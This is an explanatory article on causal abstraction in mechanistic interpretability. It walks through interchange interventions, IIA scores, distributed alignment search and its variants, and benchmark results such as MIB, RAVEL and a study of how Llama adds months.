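# Hypothesis-driven and unsupervised discovery of high-level causal models in neural networks

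## Causal models of neural networks and how they are compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, often billions, which training has adjusted. A person can read every weight and every intermediate value and still not know how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find the algorithm these computations carry out. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an explanation is correct. Roughly, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing corresponding parts of the two has matching effects.

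Scientists have applied the same theory to weather patterns and human brains, but networks suit it unusually well. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every small part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or a storm. But they lack a description of the network that a person can follow, and they disagree about where that description should come from. Some write down a candidate algorithm and test it against the network, while others want to learn the algorithm from the network itself.

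### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for computing each variable from some of the others. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. The general theory allows loops in the graph, but they aren't needed here. Without loops, the variables can be computed in order from the inputs to the outputs.

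The rules also determine the effects of an intervention, which replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged, so the change affects only downstream variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that circuits, Turing machines and ordinary computer programs all count as causal models in this sense, once their variables, and what it means to set them, are specified.

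For example, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write the addition of two two-digit numbers as a causal model in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The model's inputs are the four digits. A carry variable depends only on the two ones digits, and equals 1 if they sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the sum of the ones digits with any ten dropped, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so the last digit is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry give 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 91.

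An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, where 8 + 1 = 9 and the carry is 0. Copying the carry from the source into the base leaves the last digit at 1 and changes the tens digit to 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the model now outputs 81.

This pair of sums, from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), is a good test because 81 is the answer to neither sum. The output would be 91 if the intervention had done nothing and 29 if it had copied the source's whole answer. Some pairs distinguish these cases less well. One example in the benchmark has 17 + 75 as its base and 11 + 71 as its source. Copying the carry should give 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so an intervention that copied the whole answer would pass too. Mueller and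 colleagues include such pairs because the base and source have the same tens digits, so the intervention is less likely to disturb something other than the carry.

### The same swap inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results to the next layer as a new list. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is called a neuron. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

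A forward pass fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are the activations, its rules are the weighted sums and non-linear functions, and its graph runs from each layer to the next. This description is literal, since the code that runs the network contains the rules explicitly and a programmer can overwrite any activation midway. When the network is compared with the addition algorithm, the network is the low-level model and the algorithm, whose few variables a person can interpret, is the high-level model.

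To repeat the carry swap in a language model, a researcher first has to choose a site. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of activations for each token at each layer, so a site consists of a layer, a token position and some part of the list found there. Suppose that the part is a single neuron, number $i$ out of $d$. The researcher runs the network on "18 + 11" and records the activations $h^s$ at that layer. Then the researcher runs it on "27 + 64" as far as the same layer, which gives $h^b$, and overwrites one entry:

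$$h^{s \to b} = (h^b_1, \dots, h^s_i, \dots, h^b_d)$$

The remaining layers then finish the computation. If neuron $i$ holds the carry and nothing else, the network should output 81. Researchers often call this operation activation patching. One advantage over zeroing a neuron or adding noise is that the neuron only receives a value that some real input produces, though the patched list as a whole may be one that no input produces.

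The experiment can work as hoped in small networks. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that were trained only on arithmetic. Swapping only the carry that decides a given digit changed only that digit of the answer, and control swaps between inputs of the same carry class did not change it. The carry has been much harder to identify in large general-purpose models.

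One successful swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. This is the share of base and source pairs on which the network, after the swap, gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Here are five pairs, with invented network outputs:

| Base | Source | Carry in base, then in source | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
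| 27 + 64 = 91 | 18 + 11 = 29 | 1, 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 1, 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 18 + 11 = 29 | 27 + 64 = 91 | 0, 1 | 39 | 29 |
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 35 + 48 = 83 | 1, 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 42 + 36 = 78 | 18 + 11 = 29 | 0, 0 | 78 | 78 |

Four of the five match, so the IIA is 80%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the base and source have the same carry in the last two rows. Swapping the carry should not change the result in those rows, so a neuron with no influence on anything would score 40% on this table. Mueller and colleagues note that with randomly chosen sources, a carry swap should leave the answer unchanged about half the time. An IIA figure therefore means little unless we know which pairs were used to calculate it.

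### Variables spread over several neurons

So far the carry has lived in one neuron. There is no particular reason why it should, and a small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows what goes wrong if one assumes so. Their network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

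$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The obvious high-level model has one variable for each input and returns true if both are true.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying the first variable from the source makes both variables true in the high-level model, so its output is true. In the network, copying $h_1$ sets it to 0.60, while $h_2$ keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs false. The two outputs differ, so on this evidence the high-level model is wrong.

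But each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. If the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is treated as a point in a plane, rotating the plane back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation leaves the neurons holding 0.60 and 1.28. The total is 1.88, and the network answers "true", as predicted. The network is the same as before, and the earlier failure came from treating the neurons as the axes.

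The same reasoning applies to larger networks. The activations of a layer with $d$ neurons form a vector in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a subspace is the set of points reachable along a few such directions. A variable can be encoded in a direction or subspace to which every neuron contributes a little, and one neuron can contribute to many variables.

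An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which a researcher can then match to high-level variables. To intervene, one applies the map, copies the chosen coordinates from the source and applies the inverse. When the chosen part is an ordinary flat subspace, the whole procedure reduces to one line, which Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write as

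$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = \pi h_s + (I - \pi) h_b$$

where $\pi$ projects a vector onto the subspace and $I$ leaves it as it is. The result takes its component inside the subspace from the source and everything else from the base. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method in this field, finds a suitable subspace by gradient descent.

How flexible an alignment map should be depends on how networks store information, which is not settled. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses. The first is that individual neurons are the meaningful units, so no map is needed. The second, the linear representation hypothesis, is that information lies in linear subspaces, so a rotation or other linear map is needed to find it. The third is that information can lie in curved arrangements that no linear map would isolate. Most work assumes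 the linear hypothesis, although there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

### When one model abstracts another

Swaps and matching outputs are how researchers test a high-level model. The relation that they are testing for has a definition of its own, and it needs two translations. A state map, $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. An intervention map, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. Write $L_i$ for the low-level model under intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the high-level model under the corresponding intervention, and "Run" for the state that results from running a model. The condition is then

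$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same high-level state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. In mathematical terms, the two routes commute. In the carry example, $i$ gives the network 27 + 64 and sets the carry's subspace to the value it takes on 18 + 11. Its translation, $\omega(i)$, gives the algorithm the same sum and sets the carry to 0. When the network finishes running, $\tau$ maps its state to a carry of 0 and an answer of 81, which is the same state the algorithm reaches under $\omega(i)$. Most interventions on a network have no translation. For example, setting the subspace to a value that no input produces corresponds to no value of the carry, so the condition does not constrain it.

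If the equation holds for every intervention that has a translation, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the network. This requirement puts few limits on $\tau$, which may mix variables from across the whole network in a way that explains nothing. Constructive abstraction restricts $\tau$ further. It divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable plus one for leftover variables, and requires $\tau$ to compute each high-level variable from its own group alone.

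In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe a thirteen-variable network that takes four inputs and outputs whether the first pair and the last pair are either both matching or both non-matching. Two of its neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so $\tau$ can compute the high-level variable "the first pair matches" by checking whether the two neurons are equal. Another two neurons encode the second pair in the same way. The four neurons in the next layer correspond to nothing in the high-level model and are left out, which leaves a seven-variable circuit. Any constructive abstraction can be broken down into the three operations used here: dropping variables, merging variables into groups, and merging many numerical values into a few meaningful ones.

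When variables share neurons, as in the rotated network, no such grouping exists. Instead, we can apply an alignment map first and look for groups among the new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues call this a distributed abstraction. An alignment map is invertible and loses no information, so all the simplification happens in the grouping.

Trained networks rarely satisfy any of these definitions perfectly, and checking them in full is often infeasible. A hand-built network that compares pairs of shapes, drawn from three possible shapes, has only 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. Two-digit addition already has 8,100 sums and over 65 million combinations. Approximate abstraction replaces the strict equation with a score. The researcher chooses a measure of how closely the two sides agree, a distribution from which to draw interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the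 results. IIA is the special case that counts only whether the outputs match and takes the average. An average can obscure important failures. In the table above, the one failure is also the only pair in which the carry should have risen from 0 to 1. A researcher who wanted a stricter test could report the worst case instead.

There are other variants, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that many of them share the commuting condition. They also observe that the field has neither a unified formalism nor agreement on which notion suits which situation. Most experiments on networks report IIA.

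### What someone has to supply

An experiment like the one on the carry needs three things. The first is the set of high-level variables and their graph. In this example, the carry is a variable that depends on the ones digits and affects the tens. The second is the site in the network that holds the carry. The third is a list of predicted outputs, such as 81 for the first pair in the table. A person can supply each of these, or a method can try to find it.

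Usually the investigator writes the algorithm, and the predicted outputs follow from running it. The site is the part that researchers search for. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, try every layer at a few token positions and let DAS learn the subspace. The ingredients can come apart in other ways, though. Muratore and Mathis notice that IIA looks only at the high-level model's predicted output and never at its variables or its graph. They therefore let the investigator state the predictions directly, with no algorithm behind them. For 47 + 28, that means naming 75 and 65 as the possible answers, with and without the carry, and saying which one a swap should produce. (Naming them still requires knowing what a carry does to a sum.)

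Other methods divide an activation vector into candidate features without using a high-level model. The best-known example is sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. But Mueller and colleagues used the high-level model to choose which of those features held the carry. The term "unsupervised" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies what the method does without.

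The dispute between the approaches is over who or what supplies the high-level variables and their graph. In work with DAS, a person specifies them before the experiment begins. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, want a method to discover them instead. Better searches for sites do not resolve the disagreement, because they only locate variables that someone has already specified.

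## The case for testing a hypothesised model

The researchers who developed DAS, including Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, write down a hypothesised algorithm first because it serves several purposes that are hard to achieve without one. They accept the apparent drawback that a network may have learned an algorithm nobody has thought of.

The most basic reason to start with a hypothesis is that it gives the variables a meaning. Suppose a method with no hypothesis finds eight directions in a layer that strongly affect a network's answers to sums. The values along those directions might represent the carry, the rough size of the answer, or something with no name, and someone still has to find out which. A researcher who starts from the addition algorithm already knows what "carry" means. A subspace holds the carry to the extent that replacing its value with the value from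 another sum changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

A hypothesis also makes predictions that can fail. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. One program for this task keeps a single count, which goes up with each token read and down with each response, and stops at zero. Another keeps two counts that only go up, and stops when they are equal. Both programs always give the right answer, so their outputs differ only after a swap. Suppose the base run has read five tokens and produced two responses, while the source run has read seven tokens and produced none. If the network keeps a single count, copying it from the source run should lead to seven more responses. If the network keeps two, copying the count of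 tokens read should lead to five more, because the base run has already produced two.

Grant and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from each token to the next, kept a single count that went up and then down. Small transformers instead recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step. Some alignments were only approximate and others failed, depending on the architecture and on seemingly minor details of the task.

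A high IIA is more informative than a low one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) argues that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only correct one. A low IIA does not show that the network lacks interpretable structure. The network may encode the variable in a non-linear way that the search misses, or it may follow an algorithm that the researchers did not think to test.

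### How distributed alignment search works

The hypothesis has a more practical use too, which is to guide the search for a variable. A layer of neurons has infinitely many subspaces, and earlier researchers mostly tried out groups of individual neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues turned the choice of subspace into a training problem. For a single variable, DAS works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, $k$. The activations there form a vector of length $d$.
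2. Create a random $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix, $R$. Multiplying a vector by $R$ rotates it (and may reflect it), which changes the axes but preserves all lengths and angles.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by $R$.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back with $R^{-1}$, and let the network finish its run on the base from there.
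6. Run the high-level model on the same two inputs, swapping the hypothesised variable. Its output is the target.
7. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to produce the target, and repeat with new pairs.

Only $R$ changes during training. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.

The two-neuron network described earlier, whose neurons hold the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ rotated by 20 degrees, is small enough to follow by hand. DAS has to find the direction that holds $x_1$. With two neurons, the matrix has only one adjustable angle:

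$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose training has reached $\theta = 10^\circ$, which is not yet far enough. The base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and $k = 1$.

| Step | Base run | Source run |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) |
| Multiply by $R$ | (−0.17, 0.98) | (0.81, 1.16) |
| Copy the first coordinate from the source | (0.81, 0.98) | |
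| Rotate back | (0.63, 1.11) | |

The neurons now sum to 1.74, just below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false" where the high-level model predicts "true". A larger angle would raise the sum, so gradient descent increases $\theta$. At 20 degrees, the rotation used earlier, the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

This pair alone would make the angle too large, because the sum keeps rising until about 32 degrees, but other pairs prevent that. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the first input is 1 in both, so swapping it should leave the output at "true". But at 30 degrees the swap also copies part of $x_2$, the sum falls to 1.64, and the network outputs "false". All sixteen possible pairs give the predicted output when the angle is between about 14 and 23 degrees, so even a perfect IIA locates this direction only approximately.

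Training minimises the total error over the pairs of base $b$ and source $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(b,\,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_R(b, s),\; \mathcal{H}_V(b, s)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_R(b,s)$ is the probabilities the network gives to the possible outputs after the swap. The target, $\mathcal{H}_V(b,s)$, is the high-level model's output on $b$ when its variable $V$ takes the value it has on $s$. CE is cross-entropy, which in this case is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the target.

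The matrix appears only in the network's term, and the hypothesis only in the target. Suppose the researcher wants to find $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. The network, the inputs and the swap procedure stay the same. But copying $x_2$ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should now leave the output at "false", and copying it from (1, 0) into (1, 1) should turn "true" into "false". The targets for both pairs have changed, so the best rotation changes too. An angle of 110 degrees, which makes the first coordinate equal to $x_2$, now gives the target output for every pair.

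DAS cannot run without a hypothesis, or at least the list of outputs that a hypothesis would predict, because it would have no loss to minimise. Rotating a vector and rotating it back does not change the network, so every rotation matrix is equally good until someone specifies what output a swap should produce.

### Early results on small networks and Alpaca

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the pair-comparison task described earlier, in which (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a small network, with 16 or 32 neurons in each of its three layers, until it solved the task perfectly. Then they tested three high-level models that also solve it perfectly. One computes whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Another has a variable only for whether the left pair matches, and a third stores only the identity of the first object.

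The model with both equality relations reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer. IIA for the identity of the first object stayed close to chance (50%). The left pair's equality alone reached 99%, as expected, since it is one of the two variables in the successful model. In the second layer, the scores for both relations were at most 67%, presumably because the network had already begun to combine them into an answer.

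Individual neurons did much worse. An exhaustive search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the model with both relations. Moving the rotation that DAS had learned to the nearest alignment with individual neurons gave 73%. However, the DAS scores are the best of three training runs, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the training pairs.

They also checked whether the left-equality subspace stored the objects' identities, from which later layers could work out the equality. They trained a second rotation inside it to look for the first object, and the IIA was 51%, which is chance. The same check gave a different result in BERT, an early language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A model with one variable for negation and one for whether the first word implies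 the second scored 100%. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had stored the two words separately in this subspace, although the 100% score had made it look like a representation of their relation.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price range, such as \$1.30 to \$8.55, and an amount, such as \$3.50, and told it to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

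DAS would have needed a separate run for every possible value of $k$, the number of coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS also learns this number during training. Each rotated coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. The weights depend on a movable boundary and move towards 0 or 1 as training continues. When the method succeeded, each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

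They compared four candidate algorithms, searching seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at token positions from the first digit of the amount onwards:

| Variables in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
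| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four high-level models always give the correct answer, so Alpaca's own mistakes put a rough ceiling on their IIA. The two models that check boundaries come close to that ceiling or slightly exceed it. They are compatible, because the one with a single variable checks the upper bound in its final step. The experiment is evidence against Alpaca comparing the amount with a midpoint or carrying the whole range forward as one value, at least at the sites searched. Alpaca could still have stored the range earlier in the prompt.

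The alignment also held in new conditions. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range \$5.49 to \$8.49 and used it unchanged on \$2.51 to \$5.51, where the IIA was 95%. For the model with both bounds, the IIA was still 83% when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". These checks mattered because DAS can find apparent structure by chance. In a LLaMA with random weights, DAS reached an IIA of 69%, little better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and the IIA fell to zero in every transfer test.

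### How DAS compares with neurons and sparse autoencoders

Both experiments are small by current standards. The equality network is tiny, and Alpaca, a 2023 model, only had to answer yes or no. The experiments showed that DAS could confirm some hypotheses and reject others, but comparing it with other ways of finding variables required shared tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues provided these in 2025 with the MIB benchmark.

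Every method in this part of MIB gets the same high-level models and predicted outputs, and has to find where a language model encodes a given variable. DAS learns its own axes, while other methods start from existing ones, such as single neurons or sparse autoencoder features, and learn only which to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list these methods' scores next to those of later submissions. The table gives some of these scores as IIA percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Llama is Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma is Gemma-2-2B.

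| What the method swaps | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama | City's continent, Llama | Position of the correct choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 46 (68) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 58 (65) |
| Neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 66 (73) |
| DAS subspace | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with a non-linear step, better of two versions | not submitted | 53 (65) | 84 (89) | 81 (94) |

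DAS beats the ready-made axes on all three Llama variables. Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had hoped would correspond to meaningful concepts, do worse than plain neurons on these variables. All these methods relied on a hypothesis, so the table compares only their axes.

The carry is an exception to the success of DAS. In Gemma, DAS scores 35% at its best layer, no better than swapping the whole vector and worse than both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Even in Llama, where the best score is 65%, about a third of the swaps do not have the effect that the schoolbook algorithm predicts. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the search missed the carry or the model does not use one.

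The non-linear versions in the last row came from one team in the shared task. One passes the rotated activations through a simple squashing function, and the other also trains a small neural network to mix them. Both raised Llama's score by eight or nine points for a city's continent and by twelve points for its country, from 58% to 70%. The simpler version did not change the score for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may compute a variable themselves instead of finding one that the model uses, and they call for more controls before anyone relies on the gains.

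*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that comes close to DAS on some variables, using features learned without a hypothesis. The method divides the space of activations into many regions, each with a centre and a few directions in which activations vary around it, then uses MIB's predicted outputs to choose which centres and directions to swap. For a city's continent, it scored 86% in Gemma against 84% for DAS, and 82% against 81% in Llama. It trailed DAS by one to eight points on the city's country and language, and by much more on multiple-choice questions, where it scored 80% against 92% in Gemma and 71% against 92% in Llama. So DAS no longer has a clear lead everywhere, but fitting the axes to the hypothesis still helps a great deal with some variables.

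### Two ways to add months

MIB measures how well methods find a variable in one given high-level model. A stronger use of hypotheses is to test two competing algorithms. To answer "What month is six months after August?", a language model might take six steps round a circle of twelve months and arrive at February directly, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The circle was a natural guess because earlier researchers had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles, and that small transformers trained on this kind of wrap-around arithmetic compute with periodic functions.

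In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the two possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B. They first used DAS to find three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums, training each one separately.

In all four tasks, the swaps identified the same location, the last token of the prompt at layer 18. Each layer of a transformer has one part that moves information between tokens and another, called the MLP, that processes each token by itself. Swapping the starting month just before the layer 18 MLP had the predicted effect almost every time. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%, so the model evidently combines the two inputs in this MLP. Both algorithms are compatible with this result, but ordinary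 addition uses the same layer, which suggested a shared mechanism to Feucht and colleagues. The idea they then tested came partly from the results of earlier swaps.

In the decisive swap, researchers copied the contents of the answer subspace from "six months after August" into the model while it was working on an ordinary sum. If the model had found the month by going round the circle of months, the subspace should hold only February, not the number 14. If it had added first, the sum should come out as 14, and it did. The swaps also distinguished totals that give the same month. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but the model output 3 after one swap and 15 after the other. Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

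Swaps in the opposite direction also worked. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of these swaps gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

The same test helps to explain the model's mistakes. Llama answered every months question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where it had to wrap round to the start of the year. If the model were counting round a circle, crossing December should be no harder than any other step. When the model answered wrongly, 63% of the swaps into ordinary sums still produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

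Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding by checking which ones write into the subspaces that DAS had found. They identified 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in its MLP. As the total increases, each neuron's response repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. None has the period of 7, 12 or 24 that a circle of weekdays, months or hours would require. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

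This is good evidence that Llama doesn't use the circle to add, but it doesn't fully explain how the model answers. A good share of the swaps failed, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn 14 into February. They also tested only one model and questions that involve counting forwards.

The finding may also help explain the low scores for the carry in MIB, which includes the same Llama model. The high-level model that Feucht and colleagues propose has a variable for the total but none for a carry, and the neurons they found compute the total in several cycles at once. If Llama adds two-digit numbers this way, it may have no separate carry to find. Running DAS with the schoolbook algorithm would then give a mediocre score, which would not reveal the cycles of 2, 5 and 10.

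## What the investigator must know in advance

The main objection to testing hypotheses is that the investigator has to think of the right one first. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey causal methods in interpretability and conclude that DAS and related methods need labelled data, a clear hypothesis about how the network does a task, or both. An investigator can use these methods to measure how well a hypothesis fits, but not to find out which hypothesis to try or what is wrong with one that fails.

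The survey gives an example from Othello, a board game in which one player has black pieces and the other has white. Researchers guessed that a network that plays the game tracked which squares were black and which were white. Others later found that it tracks which pieces belong to the player about to move, so its representation of the same board flips every turn. Suppose someone had run DAS with "this square is black" as the variable. Swaps should work only when the same player is due to move in the base and the source. The IIA would therefore be mediocre for a mixed set of pairs but excellent for a set that happened to contain only Black's turns. Neither score would help the researcher discover that the variable should be "mine or my opponent's".

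Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar go further in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, arguing that testing candidate algorithms one by one takes a lot of work and that for some tasks nobody can write a candidate at all. Researchers can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but they can't propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold because they don't fully understand how to solve that problem.

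### What a DAS experiment takes as given

A researcher who uses DAS needs the algorithm and the inputs to run it on. They also have to choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions to swap, or try many combinations of these.

Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, learns the number of dimensions, but many studies still search by brute force. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fixes the size at one dimension and trains a separate subspace at every layer and every position in its sentence templates. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) uses a version of DAS that learns subspaces in several adjacent layers together. The variable therefore need not sit in a single layer, but the investigator still has to choose which layers to include.

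Three other methods require the investigator to specify less. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token position. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows down the layer before any subspace training starts. Muratore and Mathis's Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI) do not require the algorithm.

| What DAS needs | In the carry experiment | Method that reduces the need |
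|---|---|---|
| Task and inputs | Two-digit sums | None of these |
| High-level variable | The carry | None of these |
| Graph and rules | Schoolbook addition | PSI |
| Predicted outputs | 81 for one pair of sums | PSI, in part |
| Layer | Layer 18, say | PLOT |
| Token position | The last token | HyperDAS |
| Subspace size | 16 dimensions, say | Boundless DAS |

### RAVEL and the facts about a city

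Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that has become a standard test for such methods. It contains facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in all. The high-level model is little more than a lookup table. Each city has a country, a language, a continent and so on, and the prompt determines which of them the language model should output. The task is to find a part of the activations that holds one attribute but not the others.

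For example, take "Paris is in the continent of" as the base and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source. Swapping the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer at "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes alone. The overall score is their average:

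$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A method that never changed anything would have an Iso of 100% and a Cause of roughly zero, so it would score about 50%. The early results look rather poor by comparison. On Llama2-7B, with cities and other entities absent from the training data, swapping the whole activation vector scored 40.5%, sparse autoencoder features 48.6% and DAS 56.5%.

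DAS scored low partly because its usual loss rewards intended changes without penalising unintended ones. Intervening on the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss term that penalises changes to the other attributes. This version, multi-task DAS (MDAS), scored 60.1% on new entities and raised the score on new prompt wordings from 57.3% to 65.6%. It still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the model stores these attributes together.

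Huang and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the entity's name. They called this a simplification and expected better methods to use other tokens too.

### HyperDAS: finding the position from a description

HyperDAS trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose where and how to intervene in the first. Its input is a short description such as "the country of a city", along with the language model's activations on the base and the source. Suppose these are "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". The method then works as follows:

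1. The hypernetwork turns the description and the activations into a single vector.
2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, and the option of leaving each base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the last token of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes another vector, $v$, from the first and uses it to adjust a learned matrix $R'$, which defines a starting subspace.
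4. It swaps the resulting subspace between the paired tokens. If the swap works, the language model completes "Vienna is in" with "France".

The adjustment to the subspace is a reflection:

$$R = R'\left(I - \frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the resulting subspace always has the same number of dimensions, here 128 of the model's 4,096. Different descriptions give different vectors $v$ and therefore different subspaces. During training, the token pairings are weights between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can improve them. During testing, each base token can pair with at most one source token.

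On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS achieved an average Disentangle score of 84.7% with a separate hypernetwork for each of the five entity types, and 80.7% with a single hypernetwork for all five. MDAS scored 76.0% at the last token of the name. HyperDAS raised the Cause score from 56% to 71% for cities and from 74% to 93% for verbs, but hardly changed it for Nobel laureates and occupations. One round of training on a city's country took about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS. The layer still had to be chosen by hand, and the scores come from the best of layers 10 to 15.

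A search with more freedom has more ways to score well without finding the concept. For instance, a hypernetwork could perform the swap only when the base prompt asks about the attribute in the description. It would then leave the other attributes unchanged even if it had chosen the subspace badly. Sun and colleagues blocked this shortcut by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

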